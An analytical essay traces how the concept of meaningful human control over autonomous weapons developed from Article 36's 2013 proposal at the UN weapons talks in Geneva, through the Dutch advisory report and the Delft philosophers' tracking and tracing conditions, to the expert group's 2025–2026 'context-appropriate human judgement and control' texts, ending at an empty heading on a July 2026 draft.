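# The Delft account of meaningful human control in the autonomous weapons debate

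## How the term moved from UN weapons talks to Delft, 2013–2015

Meaningful human control is the requirement that humans keep enough real control over a weapon's use of force to be responsible for it. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. A British campaign group put the term at the centre of United Nations talks in Geneva from 2013, and states have disagreed ever since about what the control must consist of. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, contributed to the talks in 2015 and published a theory of meaningful human control in 2018, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

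A few weapons of this kind already exist. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the Dutch government's Advisory Council on International Affairs, gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, an unmanned aircraft that flies a search pattern over a set area and attacks radar installations that match its programmed criteria. Whoever launches it knows the area, the duration and the type of target, but not which radar it will strike. Military writers call the process of selecting and engaging a target "the loop", and say that the human in this case is "out of the loop". With the Goalkeeper, a ship's gun system against incoming missiles, the human is "on the loop" because the system picks its own targets while an operator supervises and can intervene. A human "in the loop" picks the target.

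Much of the worry about such weapons concerns blame. Unlike a soldier who shoots a civilian, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose the civilian it kills. The programmers never saw the battlefield, and nobody can punish a machine. If no human can fairly be held responsible for the death, there is a responsibility gap. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) cited this gap as one reason for a total ban. Critics also doubted that a machine could comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and keep civilian harm in proportion to military gain. In April 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether killing by machine violates human dignity and called for a moratorium.

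States took the matter to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which they had already banned blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In November 2013 they agreed to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) followed.

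### Article 36's question

The campaign group was Article 36, a British non-profit named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check the legality of new weapons. Its memorandum to delegates at the November 2013 talks, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, starts from the premise that everyone accepts some human control, since nobody would defend a weapon that roams at will and kills people without reporting back to an operator. Article 36 then argued that a human presence guarantees little, using the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. Every shot depends on that person's action, but the person cannot tell a good shot from a bad one.

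Hence the adjective, and the question that Article 36 wanted states to answer: "In the operation of AWS, what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks?" (AWS stands for autonomous weapons systems.)

The memorandum does not define the term. Article 36 instead used the example of a weapon that armies already had, the sensor-fused munition. A commander chooses an area and launches the munition over it. Its sensors search for an object that fits a programmed description, such as the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. The commander does not choose which object that is. Control in this case comes from the description of the target and the limits on where and for how long the weapon searches.

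Both can fail. A heat signature used to identify enemy armoured vehicles may also match a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. Better sensors would not fully solve this, because an object that is a lawful target in one place and at one time may be immune from attack in another. Tight limits on where and for how long a weapon operates help, because a commander can know what else is in a small area during a short period. Article 36 therefore asked states to explain how they kept control over the weapons they already had. It warned that manufacturers' claims of greater sophistication would otherwise be used to justify letting weapons operate independently over ever wider areas and for longer periods.

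Article 36 set out the legal argument behind the words "individual attacks" in a background paper of April 2016. Additional Protocol I places duties of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify the objective, choose the means, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Article 36 inferred that humans must make a legal judgement on each attack, and that a machine may not proceed from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. It conceded that one attack can include several strikes on several objects, but feared that states would broaden the concept of an attack as weapons grew more autonomous, until one approval covered a whole operation, including strikes that would be unlawful if judged separately.

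### The phrase in Geneva, 2014 to 2016

Article 36 says it coined the phrase, and others quickly took it up. The organisation was a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose coordinator, Mary Wareham, noted in *Report on Activities* (2014) that the informal meeting of May 2014 was the first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons. Heyns and the ICRAC roboticist Noel Sharkey both used the phrase there. According to the chair's draft report, quoted in Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, many speakers thought the notion could be useful, while other delegations said it needed further study. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gathered experts that month, including Richard Moyes of Article 36, to discuss the phrase alone, and published *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*.

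*Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), also written by a campaigner, is the fullest account of the next meeting, on 13–17 April 2015. It counts 90 participating countries. *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (Morley, 2015) counts 88, and reports wide agreement that control mattered but none on how to secure it. Wareham reported that 18 of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate were interested in meaningful human control, but her footnote names 19, one of which, Greece, is missing from her list of speakers. Either way, more than half of the states that spoke had shown interest in the phrase within eighteen months.

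The phrase "meaningful human control" was vague enough for a government to welcome without committing itself to a ban or to any particular view of how weapons should work. Poland called it a useful framework "without any prejudice to the final result of our deliberation". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, on the other hand, considered a requirement to keep meaningful human control equivalent to its own demand for a ban on weapons without it. In July 2015 over a thousand scientists and entrepreneurs used the phrase in an open letter to specify which offensive weapons they wanted banned.

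Several states complained about the same openness. Wareham recorded that France called the notion "too vague" and that India said its doubts had deepened because the term's purpose and implications were unclear. Switzerland said that words such as "meaningful", "effective" and "appropriate" have no meaning by themselves. The United States thought the phrase could be ambiguous or too narrow and preferred to speak of human judgment, exercised at every stage from development to use. China warned against counting silent states as supporters. The complaints came from both supporters and opponents of a ban. Pakistan, for example, wanted one and declared itself "equally confused" by the concept.

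Article 36 replied in its 2016 paper that critics were fixating on an adjective. Put "appropriate" or "sufficient" in its place, and states would still have to say what the control must include; the word marked a space for negotiation. As an answer to the Swiss objection this seems right to the point of agreeing with it. It does less for India, whose complaint was about where the negotiation was meant to lead. Article 36 did go on to propose contents:

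- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users
- accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the context
- timely human judgement, with the possibility of timely intervention
- accountability, extending beyond the commander to those who produce and maintain the system

It conceded that the list did not settle how much of each is enough. Attendance at the 2016 meeting rose to 94 countries, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), but the countries did not agree on the content of meaningful human control. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, written after the GGE had adopted its guiding principles, Amoroso and Tamburrini still found that international consensus stopped at the question of content.

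### Horowitz and Scharre's three components

An answer of a different kind came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. In CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), its representatives told the April meeting that they had not originated the concept but had studied how people exercise control over weapons today. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had published the institute's primer on the subject a month earlier. They broke meaningful human control into three components, which the Advisory Council on International Affairs rendered as follows:

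1. Humans make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the use of force is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have prepared the weapon for realistic conditions, and its users have proper training, so that people can deploy it judiciously.

The person at the fire button fails on the first two counts. A pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft visible only on instruments can pass, as can a commander who launches a weapon that nobody can recall. ICRAC had asked for much stricter control, with full awareness of the target area at the time of attack and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. The Dutch advisers, drawing on Horowitz and Scharre, answered that people have fought without perfect real-time knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons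 allow anyone to redirect or abort a shot.

That is a fair objection to ICRAC's standard, which would rule out most artillery in history, but it does not fully answer Article 36's concern. A catapult stone lands within seconds near where someone aimed it, whereas an autonomous weapon may search for hours while the information behind the decision to launch it grows old. The components set no limit on the time between launch and strike. They do cover the work engineers do long before any attack, which the phrase "individual attacks" leaves out, and this was the part of the problem that interested the Delft researchers.

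### Delft's contribution of April 2015

Van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology at Delft, spoke in Geneva on 17 April 2015, the last day of the second expert meeting. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) lists him as the only Delft speaker on its meeting page, *Réunion d'experts de 2015 sur les systèmes d'armes létales autonomes*, as does Reaching Critical Will in *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts*. The Dutch advisers cited his presentation as "Why the Future Needs Us Today: Moral Responsibility and Engineering Autonomous Weapon Systems", by van den Hoven, Phil Robichaud and Santoni de Sio.

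Van den Hoven spoke in the session on transparency and the way ahead, between a human rights lawyer and an arms control researcher. Delegates had already debated the meaning of meaningful human control on Tuesday and Wednesday, in the sessions on the characteristics of autonomous weapons. Wareham, who gave the talk one sentence, reported that van den Hoven urged proactive ethics through "value-sensitive" design and thought it unrealistic to assume that technology will be able to make the moral assessments that humans make. In value-sensitive design, engineers treat moral values as requirements from the start of a project. Ten states spoke afterwards, but by Wareham's account only Sierra Leone took up van den Hoven's proposal, replying that nobody could discuss transparency until they knew what they were looking at.

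The Dutch advisers' summary is about as short. They credited the three authors with stressing morally responsible engineering and with arguing that allocating responsibility is an important part of the design process. Neither summary defines meaningful human control or mentions the two conditions on which the 2018 theory rests. Both describe an argument for dealing with responsibility while people are still designing the weapon, because an investigation after the event may come too late. Others with Delft affiliations were working on similar ideas. In *Design for responsibility*, De Greef and Leveringhaus (2015) proposed a "partnership architecture" meant to safeguard moral perception in the use of advanced military technology.

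### The Dutch advisory report of October 2015

In the month of the Geneva meeting, the Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence requested a joint report on autonomous weapons from the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the CAVV, which advises on public international law. The ministers asked, among other things, what role meaningful human control could play. A committee led by retired general Marcel Urlings consulted four outside experts: van den Hoven, a scientist from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, a professor of artificial intelligence from Tilburg, and Miriam Struyk of PAX, a peace organisation that had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

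The AIV and CAVV defined an autonomous weapon more narrowly than most, as one that humans decide to deploy knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it is under way. This definition includes Harpy but not the Goalkeeper. They then argued that "the loop" has two senses. In the narrow loop, the weapon selects and engages a particular target. The wider loop is the whole military targeting process, which in NATO has six steps: the commander's objectives, target development, choice of capabilities, the commander's decision, mission execution and assessment of the results. During this process, someone decides which weapon to use, against what type of target, in what area and for how long. Humans can therefore be outside the narrow loop and still have a decisive role in the wider one.

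The advisers used this distinction to answer the question of responsibility. Human Rights Watch saw a gap in accountability, but the advisers thought that because the decision to use force is made earlier, accountability shifts to the commander who deploys the weapon and potentially to the person who activates it. A commander who uses the weapon in surroundings it was not designed for, or with poorly trained operators, knowingly accepts a substantial risk of war crimes, which can be enough for liability under Dutch criminal law. A commander who cannot foresee what a complex weapon will do has a reason for restraint and cannot use that unpredictability as an excuse afterwards.

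The AIV and CAVV admitted that the doctrine of command responsibility, by which officers answer for their subordinates' crimes, does not fit autonomous weapons, because a weapon is not a subordinate. They also acknowledged that the prevailing reading of the International Criminal Court's statute excludes recklessness, which would leave an accountability gap at that court, though not in national courts. A real gap would open, they said, if weapons could adapt to their surroundings and attack targets that nobody had programmed or anticipated. They thought this was unlikely to happen for decades, and limited their main conclusions to the next ten years, a period that ended in 2025.

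The advisers wrote that accountability "can thus always be traced back to a human action", the decision to deploy. The wording resembles the Delft theory's later condition that outcomes must be traceable to a human. But the advisers based their claim on the law of command and the structure of targeting, and cited no Delft work for it.

The AIV and CAVV borrowed freely from others in their account of meaningful human control. They reused Article 36's example of an operator who presses a button when it lights up, without crediting Article 36, and endorsed Horowitz and Scharre's components as the minimum content of the concept. They also considered two rival terms, judgment and predictability, which the American and French delegations had favoured in Geneva, but found both too limited to replace meaningful human control. Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks, but the AIV and CAVV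 wanted to evaluate the entire targeting process because, they argued, the human intent to use lethal force takes shape there.

The difference hardly matters for a munition that searches a small field for a few seconds, but it matters a good deal for a weapon that patrols a large area and may strike several times after a single decision. In the Dutch view, that decision can amount to meaningful control if the commander had enough information when making it. To Article 36, this looks like the stretching of "attack" that it had warned about. The advisers did agree with Article 36 that certain conditions make control harder to exercise, including longer operation, wider areas and looser descriptions of the target. In their chapter on the subject, however, they set no point at which control stops being meaningful, except when humans can no longer predict the weapon's behaviour.

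The Advisory Council on International Affairs and its partner based their legal conclusion on the wider loop. They reasoned that if existing law and targeting practice already require informed human decisions, then meaningful human control is a standard derived from them. They therefore saw no need for new legislation on it, whereas the Campaign had used the term to demand a new treaty. They recommended the standard as a benchmark for weapon reviews and a reference point for designers, and suggested that an interpretative guide might help states agree on its meaning. They judged a moratorium neither expedient nor feasible.

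The advisers cited Delft only once in this chapter, under the third component, on design, testing and training. They used the Geneva presentation to support the claim about allocating responsibility during design, and gave as a reason that it can be hard to establish who was responsible for a violation after a long mission involving many people. Van den Hoven may also have influenced the committee in conversation, but the citation supports only this point. For the "essence" of meaningful human control, the advisers relied on another philosopher, Peter Asaro, who argued that the people who decide on lethal force need training, information and time to think, and must be accountable for their decisions.

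## The Delft account of 2018 and what it asks of a weapon

By February 2018, when Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published their theory, states had been discussing meaningful human control for more than four years without settling what it consists of. The two philosophers thought that the principle had wide support, but that policy-makers and designers lacked a detailed theory of its meaning and so could not say which laws or design guidelines should follow from it. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) had given delegates much the same list of elements of control as Article 36 did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven pointed out in a footnote that such a list does not define meaningful human control.

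Van den Hoven conceived the approach, and Santoni de Sio developed the concept and led the writing. They wanted engineers to be able to use the result, so they wrote their conditions as requirements for a system. This was in keeping with the value-sensitive design that van den Hoven had recommended in Geneva in 2015. They started with weapons but meant the theory to cover self-driving cars and other machines as well.

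### Why a human in the loop is not enough

A person can be present and even able to intervene without being in control. The person may be unable to influence the part of the process that matters morally, or may have too little information, as in the fire-button example. Even someone whose deliberate act makes a real causal difference may lack control, because they may be psychologically unable to respond properly in the circumstances or may misjudge what the machine can do.

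The remaining reason is legal. Some kinds of liability need only a causal link between a person and the damage, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government can declare a commander responsible for whatever a weapon does, but if the commander lacked that knowledge or opportunity, the blame is unfair and a court may have trouble enforcing it.

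### From free will to weapons

Philosophers of free will have long asked what control people need over their actions to be responsible for them. Incompatibilists think responsibility requires a power to act free of causes such as genes, upbringing and brain chemistry. Some of them, the libertarians, believe humans have this power, while sceptics believe nobody has it and so nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even if their actions have causes. For Hobbes and Hume, it was enough that an action came from the person's own desires and not from outside force. Present-day compatibilists find this too weak, because a seriously disordered person can also act on their own desires. They think responsibility requires a capacity for rational control.

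Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopted the present-day version without taking sides in the wider debate. They chose it because it ties responsibility to the quality of the process that leads to an action, so one can ask whether a process that runs partly through a machine is good enough. If responsibility depended instead on a special power that only humans have, handing a decision to a machine might seem to end responsibility at once.

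The Delft account is based on the theory of guidance control, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in 1998. People have guidance control over an action if the mechanism that produced it, meaning their way of deciding, is their own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

A mechanism responds to reasons if it would detect a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in trouble in the street and accepts that he ought to help, but cannot make himself go outside, lacks such a mechanism. Ownership means that people have taken responsibility for how they decide. They see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to them for those effects, and they have appropriate evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly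 adopted a random procedure and cannot shift responsibility for the outcome to the coin. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons well enough but lacks ownership, because the reasons are someone else's.

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of what goes on inside one person's head. The Delft philosophers applied their account to weapons by appealing to theories of the "extended" mind, according to which human thinking can include things outside the brain. If a weapon is part of the mechanism through which a commander acts, then one can ask the same questions about the whole arrangement of people, software and sensors that Fischer and Ravizza asked about a mind, namely whether it responds to reasons and whether anyone owns it. The paper gives this step one paragraph, though a great deal depends on it. A reader who rejects the step could still find the two resulting conditions sensible,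 but could no longer rely on the paper's argument that they follow from a theory of responsibility.

### The tracking condition

Van den Hoven, who wrote this part, borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to turn responsiveness into a requirement for machines. Suppose you watch Federer serving for the match against Nadal in the Wimbledon final, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. Rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final between the same two players. Federer does go on to win this year's final. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know it, because you would have believed the same if he had lost. For Nozick, knowledge has to track the facts, including in situations that did not happen. A targeting system tracks the presence of children if it would register them if they were there and would not register them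 if they were not.

A weapon has to track both the morally relevant facts around it and the moral reasons of the humans behind it. The condition requires the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware separate a human from the effects. A system can give good results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that sorted wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. They do not require perfect reliability, and they accept that somebody will have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. Tracking can also depend on the users. A fuel gauge that always reads ten per cent too high tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about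 the error, but not for a new crew unaware of it.

The only fixed rule about whose reasons count is that they must be the reasons of humans. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the rule as covering humans "possessing free will", but the Delft philosophers set no such requirement. The relevant people might be operators, programmers or legislators, depending on the case. As the philosophers acknowledge, two people can therefore accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a weapon meets it, because they disagree about the norms it should follow. This is a serious limitation for diplomats, since states that could not agree on what "meaningful" means would have to agree on what counts as "relevant".

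### The tracing condition

The second condition adapts ownership. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but they chose to drink knowing they would still have to drive home. Responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice.

With complex machines, responsibility may trace back to people other than the operator. Airliners have collision avoidance systems that take over in split-second emergencies. Van den Hoven argued in 1998 that pilots must check beforehand, or have others check, that such systems will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must make that check feasible. If a pilot has done everything one could expect and the aircraft still crashes, responsibility may lie with an engineer, an inspector or a mechanic.

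For a weapon to meet the tracing condition, at least one human involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it must satisfy two requirements at the same time:

- This person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- This person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react morally to them because of what the system does and the role they occupy.

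The paper's abstract gives a weaker version of the condition, which requires only that the outcome can be traced back to at least one human. A signature on a launch order might be enough for that. The full condition requires more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that it should ensure that somebody along the chain is able and motivated to prevent harm, and not only identify someone to blame. The phrase "in a position to understand" fits this purpose poorly, because a commander with the manual within reach may never open it. The philosophers read the condition more strictly when they apply it. They write that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if commanders do not perceive its actions as their own, whatever their legal duties.

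They present both conditions as necessary. They never state that the two together are sufficient for control, although they sometimes reason as if this were so.

### A hypothetical case: the radar beside the hospital

Suppose a commander launches a munition to search a valley for six hours and destroy any air-defence radar of a certain type. She wants the radars destroyed, but not if the strike would kill patients in a hospital. In the fourth hour, the munition finds a radar that the enemy has just parked beside a hospital. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise the same worry about a real weapon, the Harpy NG, which can search for radars for up to nine hours, during which the enemy could move them close to schools or hospitals.

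In the first case, the munition detects only radar signals, so it strikes the radar wherever it stands. The commander's concern for the patients has no effect on what the munition does, so it fails the tracking condition. It would fail even if the radar stood in an empty field and the strike harmed no civilians, just as the image classifier's method of identifying wolves was faulty before anyone showed it a husky in the snow.

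She could keep this crude munition and still meet the condition by using it only over uninhabited desert, for twenty minutes at a time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under control if it has a dedicated lane. The restrictions on where and for how long she uses the munition resemble the limits on area and time that Article 36 found in the use of sensor-fused munitions.

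The result changes if a different commander launches the crude munition over the valley, knowing that it cannot recognize hospitals and not caring. The paper discusses a case much like this, in which a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. It concludes that the weapon meets both conditions, because it does what its commander wants and she is plainly culpable for the attack, which is a deliberate crime. This is a sensible verdict about blame, but it is strange that the same munition should meet the conditions when a callous commander uses it and not when a careful one does. One could avoid this by treating the lawmakers' reasons as the relevant ones, as the philosophers seem to do elsewhere when they object that current robots cannot track the reasoning that international law requires. The paper supports both this reading and the one on which the commander's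 reasons count.

Suppose now that the munition has a good system for recognising hospitals and holds its fire. It would do so for almost any hospital, but it is unreliable with field hospitals in tents. Assume that this is good enough to meet the tracking condition. The programmers know about the weakness but do not feel responsible for how the army uses the munition, since they assume that the commander will take care of that. The commander knows that she will answer for every strike but believes, after a short training course, that the munition recognises hospitals of every kind. The tracing condition requires at least one person who both understands what the munition can do and accepts responsibility for its use, and here nobody does both. The munition is therefore outside meaningful human control even though it did not fire on the hospital. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this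 split between programmers and commanders as a responsibility gap.

The final case adds a human in the loop. The crude munition sends an operator the message "valid target" and waits ten seconds for confirmation. The operator, who sees no picture or map, presses the button. A human has now approved this specific strike, but the combined system still fails the tracking condition because the hospital affected neither the operator's decision nor the machine's. The system could meet the condition with the same button if the operator also had an image of the site, enough time to study it and the authority to refuse.

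### Individual attacks or the whole chain

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven credit the principle to the organisation Article 36, which had asked for control "over individual attacks". Their version requires humans to stay in control of "relevant decisions about (lethal) military operations" rather than of each individual attack.

The contrast is only partial, since Roff and Moyes had already described control before, during and after the use of force, and had written that developers must build it into their designs. They were also familiar with value-sensitive design. Most of the debate was narrower, however. Ekelhof noted in a 2018 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross that discussions typically covered only the weapon and its operator during use.

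Article 36 and the Delft account disagree mainly over whether humans can exercise their judgement in advance. In its 2013 memorandum, Article 36 asked how far computer programming can serve as a form of "human" control. By April 2016 it had answered that a commander may rely on a programmed process when planning an attack, but that anyone who claims the legal judgement itself can be programmed into the machine is giving up human legal agency (Article 36, 2016). In its view, this holds however capable the machine becomes, because the law addresses humans. On the Delft account, a weapon can be under control when it tracks the reasons of designers or legislators, even if it does not always track those of the person who launched it. A munition that strikes three radars in six hours can count as under control, provided that it tracks the relevant reasons and somebody properly understands it. Article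 36's rule of a human judgement for each attack would exclude it, unless the three strikes counted as a single attack.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven placed themselves between two positions. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell wanted a human to make a "near-time decision" to start every attack. In 2016, Roorda thought that NATO's targeting procedures could secure enough control without one, much as the Dutch advisers had argued from the wider loop. The Delft philosophers agreed with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance and well ahead of time, but they did not think existing procedures would be enough for every future weapon. They cited Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess before launch, including the weapon's ability to comply with the law in that place, its resistance to hacking, the chances of switching it off at once,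 and the training of its operators. A commander who is officially required to assess all this may still be unable to do it. People who rely on computers for their decisions may also come to feel less responsible for the results.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with the critics about the weapons of the time. A robot that started attacks without supervision in an unpredictable environment would not be under meaningful human control, because it could not reliably distinguish civilians who appeared to have joined the fighting from other civilians. Better machines could overturn this judgement about the technology of 2018, but not the legal argument from individual attacks. The two authors left open that future weapons could combine high autonomy with control, given technical and institutional progress and the right kind of operation. They added in a footnote that some defensive systems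 might be both fully autonomous and under meaningful human control.

The Delft account is harder to apply than Article 36's formula. Under that formula, once states agree on how large an attack can be, an investigator can ask whether a human made a judgement about the attack in question. Applying the Delft conditions requires evidence of how the weapon would have behaved in situations that never arose and of what particular people understood, and the 2018 paper sets no thresholds for either.

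### Is delegated killing wrong in itself?

None of this would satisfy people who think it wrong for a machine to kill a human being, however well it chooses its targets. Heyns (2017) separated whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law from whether they should have power over life and death at all. Human Rights Watch (2013) told the CCW that leaving life-and-death decisions to robots "would be inherently wrong, morally and ethically", and called for meaningful human control in the next sentence, so it saw control as the remedy for this wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also list the objection among the concerns behind the principle, so it is fair to ask what their theory does about it.

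*Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Amanda Sharkey, 2019) collects many versions of the objection. In Robert Sparrow's version, which Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt, when an autonomous weapon attacks, no one in some fundamental sense decides whether the target lives or dies. The Delft account has a reasonable answer. If the weapon meets both conditions, it is part of how humans carry out their decision, and if nobody understood what it would do, control is also missing under the account. Sparrow could reply that the commander decided about radars in a valley and never about the crew of this particular radar. That is true, but a gunner who shells a map square has not decided about anyone in particular either.

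*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) holds that machines may carry out moral decisions that humans have already made, but may not make any themselves. If the commander forbids strikes within 300 metres of a hospital, the munition carries out her decision. But if the munition weighs the value of the radar against the likely deaths of patients, it seems to be making a moral decision itself. The Delft conditions do not draw this distinction, so a munition whose weighing reliably tracked the relevant human reasons would meet them.

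Docherty's version of the objection, in a Human Rights Watch report that Sharkey quotes, is that a machine cannot respect the value of a life or comprehend its loss. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not dispute this, and they state in a footnote that their account does not require the system to have any general capacity for moral understanding. Their compatibilism weakens one argument for the objection, that handing a decision to a machine makes human responsibility disappear. But Docherty's point does not depend on any view of free will, and it would hold even if it were clear who was responsible.

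The philosophers could say that this is not a complaint about control. They hold that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good, so a weapon could be under control and still be wrong to use. This reply is consistent, but it leaves out one of the concerns they started from, even though they had set out to accommodate "all relevant moral considerations". They could also count the demand that a human decide on each killing among the moral reasons a weapon has to track, and then no weapon that kills without such a decision would pass. The definition allows this but gives no reason for or against it, so the objector and the defender of autonomous weapons could both accept the Delft account and still disagree.

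Sharkey, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, concludes that they can offend against human dignity in several ways but that other weapons do too, which is a problem for the dignity objection. Heyns complained that the victim cannot appeal to the attacker's humanity, but neither can someone in the path of a cruise missile. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Dignity*, a chapter of a Leiden thesis, avoids this problem by arguing that the people whose dignity suffers are the living, who hand over to machines their responsibility to think about complex decisions of value. The tracing condition partly answers this version of the objection, since it requires at least one person to have thought about what the weapon may do and who will answer for it. However, that person may be a designer who did this thinking years before the war.

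## The Delft account in UN expert group papers and the Dutch report of 2021

The GGE started work in 2017, according to the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, so it was already meeting when the Delft theory appeared in a journal in February 2018. Delegates who wanted a detailed account of meaningful human control could have used it. It is hard to tell whether any did, because negotiated UN texts rarely cite scholars, though working papers sometimes do. Several ideas in the GGE's documents resemble the Delft account, but other people held those ideas too, so a resemblance without a citation is weak evidence of influence.

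### The guiding principles of 2019

In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), then the Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence, called them the expert group's most tangible result so far. According to the principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should consider this responsibility across the weapon's life cycle. They should also operate such weapons within a responsible chain of human command, carry out weapon reviews and assess risks from design to deployment.

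Another principle concerns "human-machine interaction", which can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. How much is necessary depends on the operational context and what the weapon can do. None of the eleven principles uses the phrase "meaningful human control".

Two of these ideas also appear in the Delft paper: responsibility stays with humans, and people other than the operator can contribute to control long before an attack. States did not need it to arrive at either idea, because the Dutch advisers had argued from the wider loop in 2015, and Roff and Moyes had described control before, during and after the use of force in 2016.

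The principles also require less than the Delft account, because a government could claim to retain human responsibility simply by declaring a commander answerable for whatever the weapon does.

### The Netherlands as participant and chair

The Dutch government was the government most likely to bring the theory to Geneva. It largely accepted the 2015 advice, and in a 2017 working paper for the GGE's first session it used the advisers' narrow definition of an autonomous weapon and supported meaningful human control. The paper was too early to draw on the published theory.

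Hoekstra and Ollongren later sorted the states in the debate into four groups. The first considers existing law adequate. The second wants to clarify it without accepting bans or new obligations, and the ministers wrote that the Netherlands had long belonged to this group. The third wants to ban some autonomous weapons, such as fully autonomous ones, and regulate the rest. The fourth wants to ban a large number of autonomous weapons. The Netherlands moved to the third group in 2022, on the advice of the second AIV and CAVV report.

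The Netherlands has chaired the GGE since 2024, through Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. In 2025 it also signed a joint paper on the "human element" with ten other European states, including France, which had called meaningful human control "too vague" a decade earlier. The paper appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

The Dutch chair drafts the text, which gives the Netherlands some influence over its wording. But the GGE works by consensus, so any delegation can reject language that looks like one country's theory. The Dutch chairmanship is therefore weak evidence that Dutch philosophy shaped the text.

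### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The parties gave the group its last mandate in 2023, under which states were to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). They could write the contents of a possible treaty without agreeing to have one. In den Bosch did this through a "rolling text", a draft divided into boxes that he revised as the talks went on.

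An early version of the text used the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Varella (2025), in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*, praised the quality of the March 2025 session's discussions on human control and reported that delegations disagreed about the term itself. By May the chair had changed the phrase to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and written a background paper on it. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) records that delegates were still debating its meaning in September.

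The phrase combines "judgement", the word the United States had preferred in 2015, with the campaigners' "control". "Context-appropriate" means that the necessary degree of control varies with the situation. The Dutch ministers had likewise argued in 2022 that shooting down a missile over the open sea calls for different restrictions from fighting in a crowded city. This is sensible, but the term sets no minimum degree of control, so two states could accept it and still disagree about almost every weapon. The tracking condition has the same weakness.

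Campaigners did little to defend the adjective "meaningful". Human Rights Watch (2025) called the new term a "related concept" and welcomed the chair's paper. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, which responds to an early version, treats the link between human control and compliance with the law as central to the draft. This is consistent with the organisation's statement in 2016 that the adjective mattered less than the content.

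In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch pointed out in January that the text obliged states to preserve human judgement and control but did not clearly prohibit weapons that inherently lack it. It also objected that the chair had deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use".

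The word "traceable" in the deleted wording does not indicate Delft influence, because engineers commonly use it for systems whose workings they can reconstruct afterwards. The wording does overlap with the Delft tracing condition, since people who can predict and explain what a weapon does meet that condition's first requirement. But it does not cover the second requirement, which concerns blame.

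### The draft of July 2026

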